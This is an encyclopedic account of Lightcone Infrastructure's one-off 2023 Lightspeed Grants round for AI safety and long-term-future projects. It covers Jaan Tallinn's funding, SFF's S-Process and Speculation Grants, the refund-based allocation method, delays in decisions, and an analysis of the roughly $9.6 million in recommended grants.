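# Lightspeed Grants: Lightcone Infrastructure's 2023 Grant Round

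## Before June 2023: the people, the funder and the model

Lightspeed Grants was a grant program for projects on AI safety and other risks to humanity's long-term future. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opened it in June 2023 and ran it once, with the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. Lightcone promised applicants a short form and a quick answer, and the round ended with recommendations for about $9.6 million in grants. Lightcone returned to grantmaking in July 2026 with a platform called Lightcone Commons.

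Most of Lightspeed's grantmaking process existed before the program. Its methods for dividing money and for paying some applicants early came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to donors, mainly Tallinn. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had helped build both methods.

### Lightcone, Habryka and Tallinn

Lightcone grew out of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The site was nearly inactive by 2016. Habryka rebuilt its software in 2017, recruited a team, and in 2018 started the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on the risks of advanced AI. The team later took the name Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a shared office for people working on these risks, and then turned a hotel in Berkeley into a conference venue, Lighthaven. Lightcone also built the S-Process, an allocation method and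 software, with SFF. On a fundraising page, Lightcone says that over $80 million in donations has passed through the S-Process in five years.

By 2023 Habryka had made grants for more than five years, both for SFF and for the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many donors. He also knew the applicant's side, because Lightcone depended on grants. Going by the dates in LessWrong's list of posts on *Lightcone Infrastructure*, he announced Lightspeed on 7 June 2023 and appealed for money for Lightcone a week later. He wanted $3 million to $6 million for the next twelve months, and said that funding had been tight since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In the second half of 2021 he had sat on the SFF panel for a round that gave money to Lightcone, though a rule barred panel members from funding any applicant with whom they had a conflict of interest.

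Tallinn became known as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. He also co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and was an investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) publicly committed to a level of giving for 2020 to 2024, and Lightspeed opened in the fourth year of that pledge. For 2024, the commitment was 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $42 million, and Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million in grants in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

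Tallinn created SFF in large part so that he could truthfully tell people who asked him for money that the decisions were out of his hands, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has served as an SFF evaluator three times.

### What Habryka wanted to change

Habryka's case for a new program began with the problems applicants faced. At the launch, he wrote that application forms were longer than necessary and that existing grantmakers could take months to reply, often with no updates in between. Donors added to the delay by each waiting to see whether someone else would fund an organisation first, which he called "donor-chicken". The uncertainty disrupts established organisations' plans and makes small experiments harder to run. Someone with an idea that takes a few weeks to test may wait longer than that for the money, then wait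 again for permission to continue if the test goes well.

Habryka thought donors had poor options too. They could look for projects among their friends, set up a foundation, or give their money to a pooled fund and see little of where it went. The Long-Term Future Fund, which he gave as an example of a pooled fund, had been publishing fewer explanations of its grants. He wanted donors to see the applications, choose whose judgement to rely on, and know what other donors were about to fund. He expected many new donors because public interest in the dangers of AI had just risen sharply.

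Habryka gave no figures for any of this, and he had been a grantmaker in the field he was describing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s own timetable supports him at least on speed. In 2026 it still told applicants that a round takes about six to eight months, with most of the money coming after that. Habryka called Lightspeed a kind of spin-off from SFF, and said he also meant it to create competition between different ways of distributing money from Tallinn and other funders.

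### SFF and the S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had grown fast by then. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2.01 million for the earliest round, in late 2019, and $21 million for the first half of 2023, about twice what SFF had expected to distribute in that round. The eight rounds up to that point total roughly $66 million.

The "S" in S-Process stands for "simulation". A panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, reads the applications. For each project, a Recommender enters a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. In 2021, the software let Recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve between those points. With no bend, the curve was a straight line, so for a project that could use up to $1 million,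 the dollar after the first $500,000 counted for half as much as the first.

An algorithm then takes turns on behalf of the Recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). On each turn it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever project that Recommender's curves then rate highest, and it continues until it has allocated all the money. The Recommenders look at the result, vote on which projects to discuss, and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders enter curves that show how far they want to defer to each Recommender, and they can still adjust the final amounts. Their choices affect how much money each Recommender directs. In the second half of 2021, the Recommender with the most had about twice as much as the one with the least.

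The turn-taking favours a project with one strong backer over one that everybody mildly likes. The attraction is that an unusual project needs to convince only one person. On a panel of six, a project that one member puts at the top of the list receives money on that member's first turns, whatever the other five think. A project that all six consider decent receives nothing if each of them places it below the point at which their money runs out. SFF intends this, and warns readers that its recommendations do not represent the panel's average opinion.

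Mowshowitz, who was on the 2021 panel, saw a danger in the same feature. The algorithm made little distinction between a Recommender who found a project unexciting and one who found it harmful, so a single enthusiast could fund something that the rest of the panel thought dangerous. The others could argue, and in an extreme case threaten an ultimatum, but they could not enter a negative number, and he proposed that they be able to. He also noticed that the straight-line curve rewarded large requests. A Recommender who wanted a project to have $200,000 might have to say it could use $400,000, and applicants who understood this would ask for more.

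In 2025, SFF gave the average opinion some weight by adding a simulated panel member, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of everyone else's. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this member accounted for $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million in recommendations, so about nine tenths of the total was still based on individuals' choices.

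### Speculation Grants

In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers and gave each of them a personal budget for fast grants, about $4 million in all, because a panel that deliberates for months is of little use to a project that will run out of money in six weeks. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 of these Speculation Grants, which range from $10,000 to $250,000 and total about $1.7 million. The list reflects individual tastes. It includes the Language Model Safety Fund, but also a caving society, a mathematics circle in Oregon and several other groups that teach mathematics to young people. SFF cautioned that such grants might not fit its own long-term vision.

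Habryka designed the process and its software with Andrew Critch, and both hold budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sets out the rules in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A grantor, whom SFF now calls a Speculator, can approve a request alone, in principle within a week, although SFF promises no deadline. The applicant must still complete the full application, because the next regular round will evaluate the project after the fact.

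That round then deducts what the project has already received. If the fast grant was Y dollars and the recommended total is Z, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y), so the project ends up with the larger of the two sums. In 2025, for instance, the biosecurity group SecureBio had already received $20,000 of a recommended $754,000, so $734,000 remained to be paid. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000, more than the $383,000 recommended, and kept the full amount. An applicant cannot lose money by asking for a fast grant, though a poor evaluation afterwards may hurt its reputation and the Speculator's.

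A speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry showing how much of Tallinn's money SFF plans to grant on that person's advice. Each Speculation Grant reduces the budget and creates what SFF calls an "impact future", after the financial contracts whose value depends on a later price. The next round determines what the impact future is worth, and SFF uses that value to refill the budget.

SFF explains the arithmetic with an invented example. A Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant, which leaves Alice with $150,000. After the next round's Recommenders have entered their curves, SFF values the grant by running the software in a special mode that leaves out other funders and, if Alice is on the panel, her own curves. The most valuable dollar of Tallinn's money anywhere in the round, called the "first dollar", counts as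 $1. Other dollars count for less, so the grant is valued at less than $50,000, in this case $33,000.

Tallinn then chooses a total sum for refilling budgets. SFF divides this sum by the combined value of all the Speculation Grants under review to get a multiplier that applies to every Speculator. If the multiplier is 3, Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

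So Alice gives away $50,000 and ends up with a larger budget than she started with. This depends as much on the multiplier as on her judgement. At a multiplier of 1, her budget would have fallen to $183,000, and even an excellent grant would have reduced it. At 3, a grant adds more to her budget than it takes out if the panel rates its average dollar as more than a third as valuable as the best dollar in the round. Speculators may also compete with each other. If Tallinn sets the refill as a fixed sum B, a grant of value v earns its Speculator B × v/V, where V is the total value of all the grants, so one Speculator's success shrinks the others' shares.

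The scheme gives more influence to people who spot good projects early, without requiring a committee to approve each grant. Its weakness is that the next round's panel decides which projects count as good. That round may come only months after the grant, before most projects have much to show, so the panel mainly judges promise. SFF says openly that Alice's best strategy for a larger budget is to choose grants that the next round will value highly. This rewards her for predicting the panel's choices, and the safest prediction is a well-known applicant with many admirers. But if the panel would have recommended at least $50,000 for that applicant anyway, Alice's grant has changed only the date of payment, and she still collects the full refill. She gets little refill for rescuing a project that the panel fails to appreciate, which is where a fast grant from an independent person could make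 the most difference. SFF leaves her free to fund such projects, but she then has less to grant later.

When SFF publicised the scheme, a reader raised the further problem that it could encourage harmful grants. A risky grant might do more harm than good on average, but have a one-in-ten chance of looking better to the next panel than all the other Speculation Grants combined. If the value of an impact future cannot fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to make that grant, especially if nobody else would. The formula itself does not discourage this, but there are other reasons to expect restraint from well-chosen Speculators. They gain no money for themselves, they have reputations to protect, and SFF treats the settlement as non-binding and may change it.

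The scheme grew despite this. Combined budgets rose from $4 million to about $10 million while the number of Speculators stayed at about 20, and by February 2025 about 40 Speculators had about $20 million. A project now also needs one of these grants to be sure of a place in a regular round. SFF said in 2026 that over 95% of evaluated applications had received one, though the share among all applicants is probably lower. SecureBio's $20,000 seems to have served more to get it into a round than as emergency funding. In June 2023 the grants' main attraction was still their speed, and Lightspeed arranged for SFF's Speculators to fund Lightspeed's applicants from these same budgets.

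## June to August 2023: how applications were made and decided

### What Lightcone offered

In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) announced a budget of $5 million and invited requests from $5,000 up to the full amount. The form was meant to take one to two hours. Applicants had 30 days to submit it, and Lightcone promised an answer within 60 days, around the start of August. Anyone who opted into "venture grants" would hear within 14 days of submitting. Habryka wanted to eventually answer most people within two weeks, and regarded the 60-day limit as a cautious start.

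Individuals, nonprofits and projects that were not legal entities could all apply. If a project had no charitable status, Hack Club Bank would provide fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives the grant on the project's behalf and takes a fee. Lightspeed could fund someone's PhD or salary, as long as the person did enough visible work for the public benefit to satisfy the US tax authorities.

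Habryka named four areas in which he thought a project was most likely to change humanity's long-term future:

- reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI
- preventing the development or spread of new pathogens
- improving the reasoning of key decision-makers around the world
- finding "crucial considerations", meaning insights that could change how people understand the future

He also expected to fund several projects outside these areas. To show what he had in mind, he listed seven earlier grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF that he thought particularly good. Five were about AI safety: $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research, $316,000 for SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, $82,000 for a year of Robert Miles's videos, $72,000 for a retreat for the winners of a research contest, and $23,544 for twelve episodes of Daniel Filan's podcast. The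 other two were $200,000 for three people to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting site, and $13,000 for a group of scientists developing a COVID vaccine that people could give themselves. All seven were far below the $5 million limit.

### Filling in the form

Applications could be short. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, used fewer than 300 words to ask for $500,000 for Manifund, a program that gives individuals budgets from which to make grants. His project summary is a link to an existing forum post with a few sentences added, his track record is one sentence, and his budget has three lines: about 60% for new grantmakers, 30% for topping up the good ones and 10% for operations. He gave one reference and chose to wait for the end of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later published a list of most of Lightspeed's grants, and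 Manifund is not on it.

Chen could be brief because he had a public record to point to. Applicants without one had more to explain, and individuals also had to work out their payroll costs, including self-employment tax. One commenter objected that nobody could settle their tax position in an hour or two. Habryka agreed that it could be tricky but advised people to apply anyway. For applicants who tended to overthink or procrastinate, Lightcone held a two-hour video call every Thursday until the deadline, where they could fill in the form together and ask questions. Another commenter, Ulrik Horn, was grateful that the form was so similar to the Long-Term Future Fund's.

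Applicants could edit their answers after submitting them, though less smoothly than Habryka had planned. The database software let applicants see who else had access, so he protected privacy by approving each access request by hand. Lightcone's staff and collaborators, the evaluators and the funders could all read the applications, and any of them might publish their evaluations. Applicants could put confidential information in a separate field, which the same people could read but would not publish.

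### The evaluators

About five evaluators judged the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them together, looking for general reasoning ability and for networks that included the applicants or their references. Each evaluator received $20,000, about $100,000 in total, or 2% of the original budget.

Lightcone has not made the names of the five evaluators public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names panel members who agree to it, and its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) identifies three of the six people on the preceding panel: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo. Habryka has written about evaluating Lightspeed's applications, but it is unclear whether he was one of the five.

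The missing names matter because Lightcone selected evaluators partly for whom they knew. Someone who has worked with an applicant may know things that a two-hour application form would not reveal, which helps when a panel must assess hundreds of applications in a few weeks, but they may also favour friends. Without the evaluators' names, rejected applicants and outside donors cannot check for such ties.

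None of the Lightspeed evaluators sat on the SFF panel immediately before or after the round, so Habryka told organisations that it was worth applying to both Lightspeed and SFF.

### Dividing the money

The evaluators entered a marginal value function for each project, as an SFF panel does. Each funder then decided how much money each evaluator would direct. From there Lightspeed's published method differs from SFF's. Instead of turn-taking, Habryka described a system of refunds:

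1. The software works out what each evaluator would fund with their budget if nobody else were taking part.
2. Where several evaluators have funded the same dollar of a project's budget, the software splits the cost between them and refunds the rest. If four evaluators each give a project $1,000, the project gets $1,000 and each evaluator gets back $750.
3. Each evaluator spends the refund on their next choices, again ignoring what the others are doing.
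4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

In general, if *k* evaluators fund the same dollar, each pays 1/*k* of it and gets back (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, have $100,000 each. Both give $60,000 to project X, and A gives the remaining $40,000 to project Y while B gives it to project W. X needs only $60,000, so A and B each pay $30,000 and get $30,000 back. A spends the refund on project Z, and B spends it on project V. These choices do not overlap, so there is nothing more to refund and the process stops.

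| Project | Paid by A | Paid by B | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Y | $40,000 | – | $40,000 |
| W | – | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Z | $30,000 | – | $30,000 |
| V | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If A and B had sent their money without consulting each other, X would have received $120,000, twice what either thought it should get, and Z and V would have received nothing. If each had relied on the other to pay for X, X would have received nothing. Habryka wanted to prevent both mistakes.

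The evaluators do not have to agree on the amount. If B had wanted X to have only $40,000, the two would have split the first $40,000 and A would have paid the other $20,000 alone, so X would still have received $60,000. As at SFF, one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money is enough to fund an application, and the published steps include no way for a sceptical evaluator to reduce the amount.

The method also doesn't lose money when evaluators agree about everything. If A and B had identical opinions, they would fund $100,000 worth of projects on the first pass and get half of their money back. They would then fund another $50,000, then $25,000, and so on. The total is 100,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = $200,000, so together they would act like a single evaluator with both budgets.

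Refunds can also divide the cost of a shared favourite more evenly than taking turns does. Suppose A ranks X first, and B ranks W first and X second. If they took turns, A would put $40,000 into X while B funded W. They would then split the remaining $20,000, so A would pay $50,000 for X and B would pay $10,000. With refunds, each would pay $30,000, regardless of who ranked X higher.

But an evaluator can still gain by hiding an opinion. If A guesses that B will fund X, A can leave X out. B then pays the full $60,000, A has $60,000 to spend on Z instead of $30,000, and V gets nothing. If B makes the same guess about A, nobody funds X. This is the "donor-chicken" that Habryka complained of, but among evaluators instead of donors. The refunds prevent it only if the evaluators enter their honest opinions. Lightcone had settled on the method after trying many variations, but Habryka admitted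 that as a whole it rested on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions", which he did not list.

Funders did not have to commit in advance. They could read the evaluators' reasoning before changing how much they gave or withdrawing, and they could bring their own evaluators. These terms suited a donor who was new to the field and wanted to see the projects before deciding on a sum. They also meant that Lightcone could not calculate the final grants until the funders had decided.

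### Venture grants and the link with SFF

Applicants who could not wait until August could tick a box to allow venture grants and briefly explain the urgency. A separate group of evaluators could then fund them immediately, each acting alone. Habryka planned for Lightspeed to have its own group of evaluators, whose budgets would depend on their results, as at SFF. To get started quickly, he borrowed SFF's Speculators and their existing balances.

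Applicants could choose an option on the form that had them considered for both a venture grant and the main round. Habryka asked people to opt in to venture grants only if a faster answer would really help them, since the Speculators could fund only a limited amount. However, he recommended the fast option to people who were unsure whether they would go ahead or who had several projects in mind, because Lightcone would have to rework the allocation if they withdrew after it had divided the money. Over 200 people chose to be considered for both, in a round with about 600 applications.

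Lightspeed shared SFF's main funder, used a version of its allocation method and drew on its Speculators' budgets, so some readers thought it looked like SFF under another name. One of them, Ian David Moss, said he was "super confused" about how the two were related. The main difference he could see was speed, and he asked whether organisations should apply to both. Habryka answered that Lightspeed was both a spin-off and a competitor. He said applicants would already find it quite different to deal with, and that he had also made many changes to the software and evaluation process that they would not see. He expected the two to diverge much more in later rounds, once Lightcone controlled the whole process. Lightspeed never had a later round, so its separate panel remained the clearest difference.

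Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also had to coordinate, because they ran at the same time with similar applicants. To avoid giving anyone too much, SFF waited for Lightspeed's amounts and entered them into its own process before setting its grants. Applicants to both got a second opinion, but the SFF panel was deciding how much to add to Lightspeed's recommendation.

### How fast it was

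Readers doubted the timetable from the start. One commenter on the Lightspeed Grants announcement wrote that organisations in the effective altruism movement, from which many of the applicants came, often failed to reply when they had promised to, and asked why this program would be different. Habryka called the criticism fair but was "quite confident" about early August because the evaluation process depended on that date. He also expected to answer venture applicants within 14 days, but warned that this might mean rejecting many of them. A member of the LessWrong team thought "lightspeed" ought to mean about 24 hours and suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants".

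At least one venture applicant got an answer within a week but still had not received the money two months later. Habryka said Lightcone was still completing the legal and financial arrangements for venture grants, and that he expected to pay people within a day or two of finishing them. He offered advances to anyone who needed them in the meantime.

Other venture applicants seem to have waited longer for an answer. On 29 July, Lightcone emailed the group of over 200 to say that the time for venture grants was over and that any money would now come from the main round. Emmanuel Nnadi, who had applied for money to look for pathogens in wastewater in places without a central sewage system, such as parts of Nigeria, later posted the email. In the text Nnadi quoted, Lightcone said it expected to announce final decisions on 14 August and send the money by the end of the month. By 29 July, even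 someone who had applied on the last day had been waiting 23 days. Habryka later wrote that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. That can be true only if Lightcone had already turned these applicants down for one, but the email reads more like the first they had heard of it.

The 60 days ended on 6 August. Lightcone sent Nnadi another email on 8 August, but it bounced. Months later he wrote that he had heard nothing and assumed he had been rejected. Habryka checked the records, apologised and sent him the contents of the bounced email. Habryka said that the vast majority of unsuccessful applicants had received their answer on time.

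The successful applicants had to wait longer. Habryka said this was mainly because the funders had to decide how much to give and which evaluators would direct the money. He had allowed a week for this and now expected it to take about three. Tallinn was busy with other opportunities that had come up at the last minute, and Habryka had no quick way of reaching him. Habryka thought the results would have been about four days late even without that delay, because the number of applications had led him to make administrative mistakes and the evaluators had to correct some of their figures and evaluate a few more projects. He offered to tell individual applicants their chances of getting money, which were over 95% for some.

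JJ Hepburn, who ran the organisation AI Safety Support, later discussed Lightspeed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had closed his organisation partly because he could not face applying for grants again. He argued that certainty matters more to applicants than speed, so an answer after 35 days when they expected 30 is worse than one after 85 days when they expected 90. He thought it unwise to name a program after the thing other grantmakers were failing at, because people would expect too much. He also thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a fast program, because as far as he knew nobody had run it quickly, and one missing input could hold up the whole calculation. He wrote that the decisions had taken much longer than expected, but that Lightspeed had given applicants a clear date at the outset and had handled the delay well. He thought it was much better than the Long-Term Future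 Fund in this respect, and wanted to see it run again.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-Process. He said both included fast grants that one person could approve alone, and that he knew of no quicker way to make a funding decision. He also disputed that the main decisions had been very late. He remembered a small problem, but said Lightcone had announced the decisions at the deadline or "maybe a week or two later".

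He was right that a Speculator could decide quickly, but most applicants depended on the main round, and his 2023 explanation of that round supports Hepburn. The evaluators had nearly finished, and the funders' figures were holding up the calculation. He also remembered the delay somewhat favorably to Lightspeed, since the extra time he had expected the funders to take came to about two weeks before counting the mistakes. Even so, most successful applicants probably had an answer within three months of the launch, far sooner than they would have from an SFF round. But the applicants whose answers came late were the ones about to receive money, and they were relying on those answers to leave jobs, hire staff or pay rent.

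## From August 2023: what the round funded

### Requests and money

Roughly 600 applicants asked Lightcone for a total of about $150 million, or $350 million if each had received the most they said they could use. At the average request of $250,000, the announced budget of $5 million would have paid for about 20 projects. One applicant, who learned the totals from the rejection email, was surprised by the size of the gap.

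Habryka evaluated the applications himself and found $15 million to $20 million in grants that he would have made by the standard he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. Since he expected the round to distribute between $5 million and $10 million, he warned that most of these projects would not get funding.

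The round's recommendations totaled $9.62 million, a third to a half of what Habryka thought worth funding. Lightcone has not published the evaluations, so it is unknown how many of his picks received money. His standard may have been generous, since he formed it partly when money was plentiful. Mowshowitz, who sat with him on the SFF panel in late 2021, wrote that any one member given that round's whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. At the time, an applicant mostly had to look better than nothing. But even Habryka's higher estimate covers only a fifth of the money requested in 2023.

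It was also harder to get a grant from Lightspeed than it had been from the Long-Term Future Fund. *April 2023*, a report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), put the fund's acceptance rate over the previous sixteen months at 37.4%, counting the applications it turned down without a full review. Lightspeed's list has 95 entries, so about 16% of its applications succeeded. They received about 6% of the money requested. The average Lightspeed grant was about $101,000, compared with about $40,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Timing may explain part of the difference in acceptance rates, because the fund's figure includes most of a year before FTX collapsed.

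### Large and small grants

Lightcone never published its own list of grants. Tallinn asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to include them in the announcement of its round for the second half of 2023, and Habryka later said that a separate list seemed less urgent after that. SFF says its table covers "most" of the recommendations, but the Lightspeed entries add up to $9,623,415, which matches the announced total, so little or nothing seems to be missing.

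The median grant was $54,900. The ten largest made up 37% of the money, and 29 of the 95 grants exceeded $100,000. The largest was $493,000, less than a tenth of the $5 million maximum, and went to Orthogonal, a group working on a mathematical approach to AI alignment.

Five grants were smaller than $5,000, the minimum request. Two were for $1,000 each, one for work on AI and biology policy and one for interpretability tools, which help researchers see how an AI system works internally. For someone hoping to live on the grant, $1,000 would be little better than a rejection. Daniel Filan's podcast received $2,200, although Habryka had used an earlier, larger grant to it as one of his examples at the launch. The allocation method naturally produces such small grants because it compares projects one slice of funding at a time and can stop after the first slice.

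Three more of Habryka's seven examples are also on the list. FAR AI, formerly the Fund for Alignment Research, received $472,577, and SERI MATS received $297,818. A project listed as "Miles AI Safety Info", presumably Robert Miles's, received $97,000.

### The second tranche

In Tranche 1, Lightcone awarded $5.67 million, slightly more than the original budget, to 68 recipients. Tranche 2 added $3.95 million. Habryka later recalled that Lightcone had received more money after the decisions and had reversed some rejections.

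The 27 recipients who appear only in tranche 2 are probably the applicants whose rejections were reversed, or most of them. They received $1.92 million. The other $2.04 million went to 51 of the original recipients, often in small amounts, with eight of them getting exactly $1,000 more. Some received much more. Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems could be used for hacking and deception, went from $195,500 to $401,627, and Epistea, a Prague organisation that supports research and events, went from $40,000 to $229,000.

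Without the extra money, only about 11% of applications would have succeeded. The late funding also meant that some people had to undo plans they had made after being rejected, which is a drawback of letting funders settle their contributions late.

### What kinds of projects

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the purpose of 68 of the 95 entries, which account for nearly half the money, as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". It lists the other 27 as "general support", so the public list does not describe any project beyond its name. The announcement seems never to have appeared. When someone compiling a list of AI safety funding asked where to find Lightspeed's grants, Habryka pointed to SFF's table and said Lightcone might soon release a retrospective.

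This is awkward given Habryka's complaint that the Long-Term Future Fund was explaining fewer of its grants. Bergal and colleagues withheld public reports on 52 of that fund's 327 grantees, at those grantees' request. Lightspeed's funders got the insight Habryka had promised them, but everyone else got less than the Long-Term Future Fund offered.

Any sorting of the grants therefore rests on their names and on what is known of the organisations. A rough one looks like this:

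| Kind of project | Entries | Tranche 1 | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research organisations | 10 | $1.88m | $2.48m | 26% |
| AI safety research by individuals and small teams | 25 | $1.28m | $2.12m | 22% |
| Law and policy | 12 | $1.23m | $1.77m | 18% |
| Community bodies and regranting | 8 | $0.17m | $1.05m | 11% |
| Training, events and support for new researchers | 15 | $0.54m | $1.03m | 11% |
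| Other or unclear | 15 | $0.35m | $0.77m | 8% |
| Explaining AI risk to the public | 6 | $0.10m | $0.23m | 2% |
| Campaigns for a pause or moratorium | 3 | $0.12m | $0.14m | 1% |
| Biosecurity | 1 | – | $0.03m | under 1% |

Several entries could go in another row. For example, moving the $325,800 "Campos Safer AI Project", one of the larger entries, from policy to research would change each row's share by about three percentage points. Either way, about half the money went to research, nearly all of it on AI safety.

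Besides Orthogonal, FAR AI and Palisade, the larger research organisations that received grants included the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience in Israel ($339,900), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour ($277,169), and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague ($231,500). Among individuals and small teams, the largest grants were $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory", $266,000 for "Payor Alignment Research" and $244,500 for "Wang AI Safety Research".

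Lightspeed differed most from SFF in grants of this second sort. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), applicants to the parallel SFF round had to use a form for charities or a form for companies. Lightspeed had no such restriction. Of its 95 entries, 84 received no recommendation from the SFF round, and many of these are people who would have needed a sponsoring charity before SFF could consider them.

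In law and policy, "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" received $404,200, the third-largest grant of the round, for which no purpose was published. The Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research on long-term risks, received $302,900, and the Campaign for Responsible AI received $250,000. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $226,500.

The three campaigns for a pause in AI development got much less: $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", $30,000 for "Colbourn AGI Moratorium" and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI. All three were in tranche 1, so at least one evaluator rated each of them highly enough to fund it from the first money available. The campaigns may have asked for small sums, since most of them were new in 2023. Lightcone has not published the amounts they requested.

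Most of the training money went to two related programs, SERI MATS and MATS London, which together received $580,118. An alignment conference listed as "Gleave Alignment Summit" received $187,500. Much smaller grants supported local groups, a hackathon and a scholarship.

Community bodies received 22% of tranche 2 but only 3% of tranche 1. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which run its events, online services and community health work, received $405,000 between them, all in tranche 2. Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours also received their money in tranche 2 ($76,000 and $12,000 respectively). Evaluators may have liked these projects but ranked them below research. Tallinn may also have given more of the extra money to evaluators who favoured them. Nobody has published how the funders divided the money among evaluators in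 either tranche.

Preventing new pathogens was one of Lightspeed's four stated priorities, but the only clear biosecurity grant was $32,930 to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. A few grantees with a broader focus, such as Cavendish Labs, also work on pandemics. SFF gave more to biosecurity in its own round, with a further $803,000 for SecureDNA and $548,000 for SecureBio. Good biosecurity applicants may have applied to SFF instead.

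As Habryka had expected, several grants fell outside the priority areas. They include $62,800 for "Monson Energy Surface Extraction", $30,000 for a "War Strategy Study", $16,800 for work on the replication crisis in science, and $59,200 to hire an assistant, apparently for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand has three entries totaling $101,800, one each on stimulants, vegan nutrition and "paradigms".

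Some recipients of small grants later attracted much more funding. The engineering company Amodo Design received $41,000 from Lightspeed, then recommendations for $1.23 million in a special 2024 Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round on hardware for controlling the use of AI chips, according to SFF's running list of grants. PauseAI's global organisation received $20,000 from Lightspeed, then recommendations for about $1.5 million in SFF's 2026 round. This is weak evidence that the Lightspeed evaluators chose well, because most of the later money also came from Tallinn and an earlier grant can itself make an applicant look more credible. About a third of PauseAI's $1.5 million, though, came from a different donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

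### How the money was counted

SFF's panel set a total for each applicant to both programs and recommended the amount Lightspeed had not already covered. Apollo Research's total was $882,500, so SFF and its sister organisation for grants to companies, Survival and Flourishing Corp, recommended $605,331 on top of Lightspeed's $277,169. Eleven organisations received recommendations from both programs.

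Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $9.16 million, for a total of $18.78 million. SFF expected payments to total $21.29 million. The extra $2.51 million came from Speculation Grants that exceeded the later recommendations and from a $1 million grant Tallinn made on his own initiative to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

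Speculation Grants also replaced some of the money Lightspeed had recommended, most clearly for Orthogonal. Lightspeed recommended $438,000 in tranche 1 and $55,000 in tranche 2, and SFF's panel recommended nothing. Orthogonal had also been awarded a $275,000 Speculation Grant, which SFF counted against tranche 2 and its own recommendation, but not against tranche 1. Because the grant exceeded the tranche 2 amount, that amount was not paid separately, and Orthogonal was due $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000.

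SFF's usual deduction would have left it with $493,000. Orthogonal did better by $220,000, presumably because Lightcone had already committed the first tranche.

The same thing happened to the whole Lightspeed recommendations for SERI MATS ($297,818), Wytham Abbey ($76,000) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($22,125). All three kept larger Speculation Grants instead. With Orthogonal's $55,000, these amounts total $450,943, so Lightspeed's recommendations led to about $9.17 million in payments on top of the Speculation Grants.

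Habryka has put the total at "around ~$10MM", which fits the table, but on a Manifund fundraising page he wrote that Lightspeed had distributed about $8 million. Subtracting the absorbed grants does not bring the total that low. Some recipients may have withdrawn or never completed the paperwork, or Habryka may have been working from memory. The $9.62 million is the best-documented figure, but it is a total of recommendations, and Lightcone has not published a final list of payments.

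The Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list can mislead readers further. It records $55,000 for Orthogonal, which is the part that the Speculation Grant replaced. It leaves out tranche 1 and every grant whose purpose was still to be announced. It includes only about $2 million of Lightspeed's $9.62 million, so anyone who uses it to add up Tallinn's giving will miss most of the round.

Habryka had hoped for many new donors, but they made little or no visible contribution to this round. In the joint table, SFF lists every Lightspeed dollar under Tallinn's name. It also calls him the round's "largest" funder, which suggests there were others, but the table does not show any contributions from them separately.

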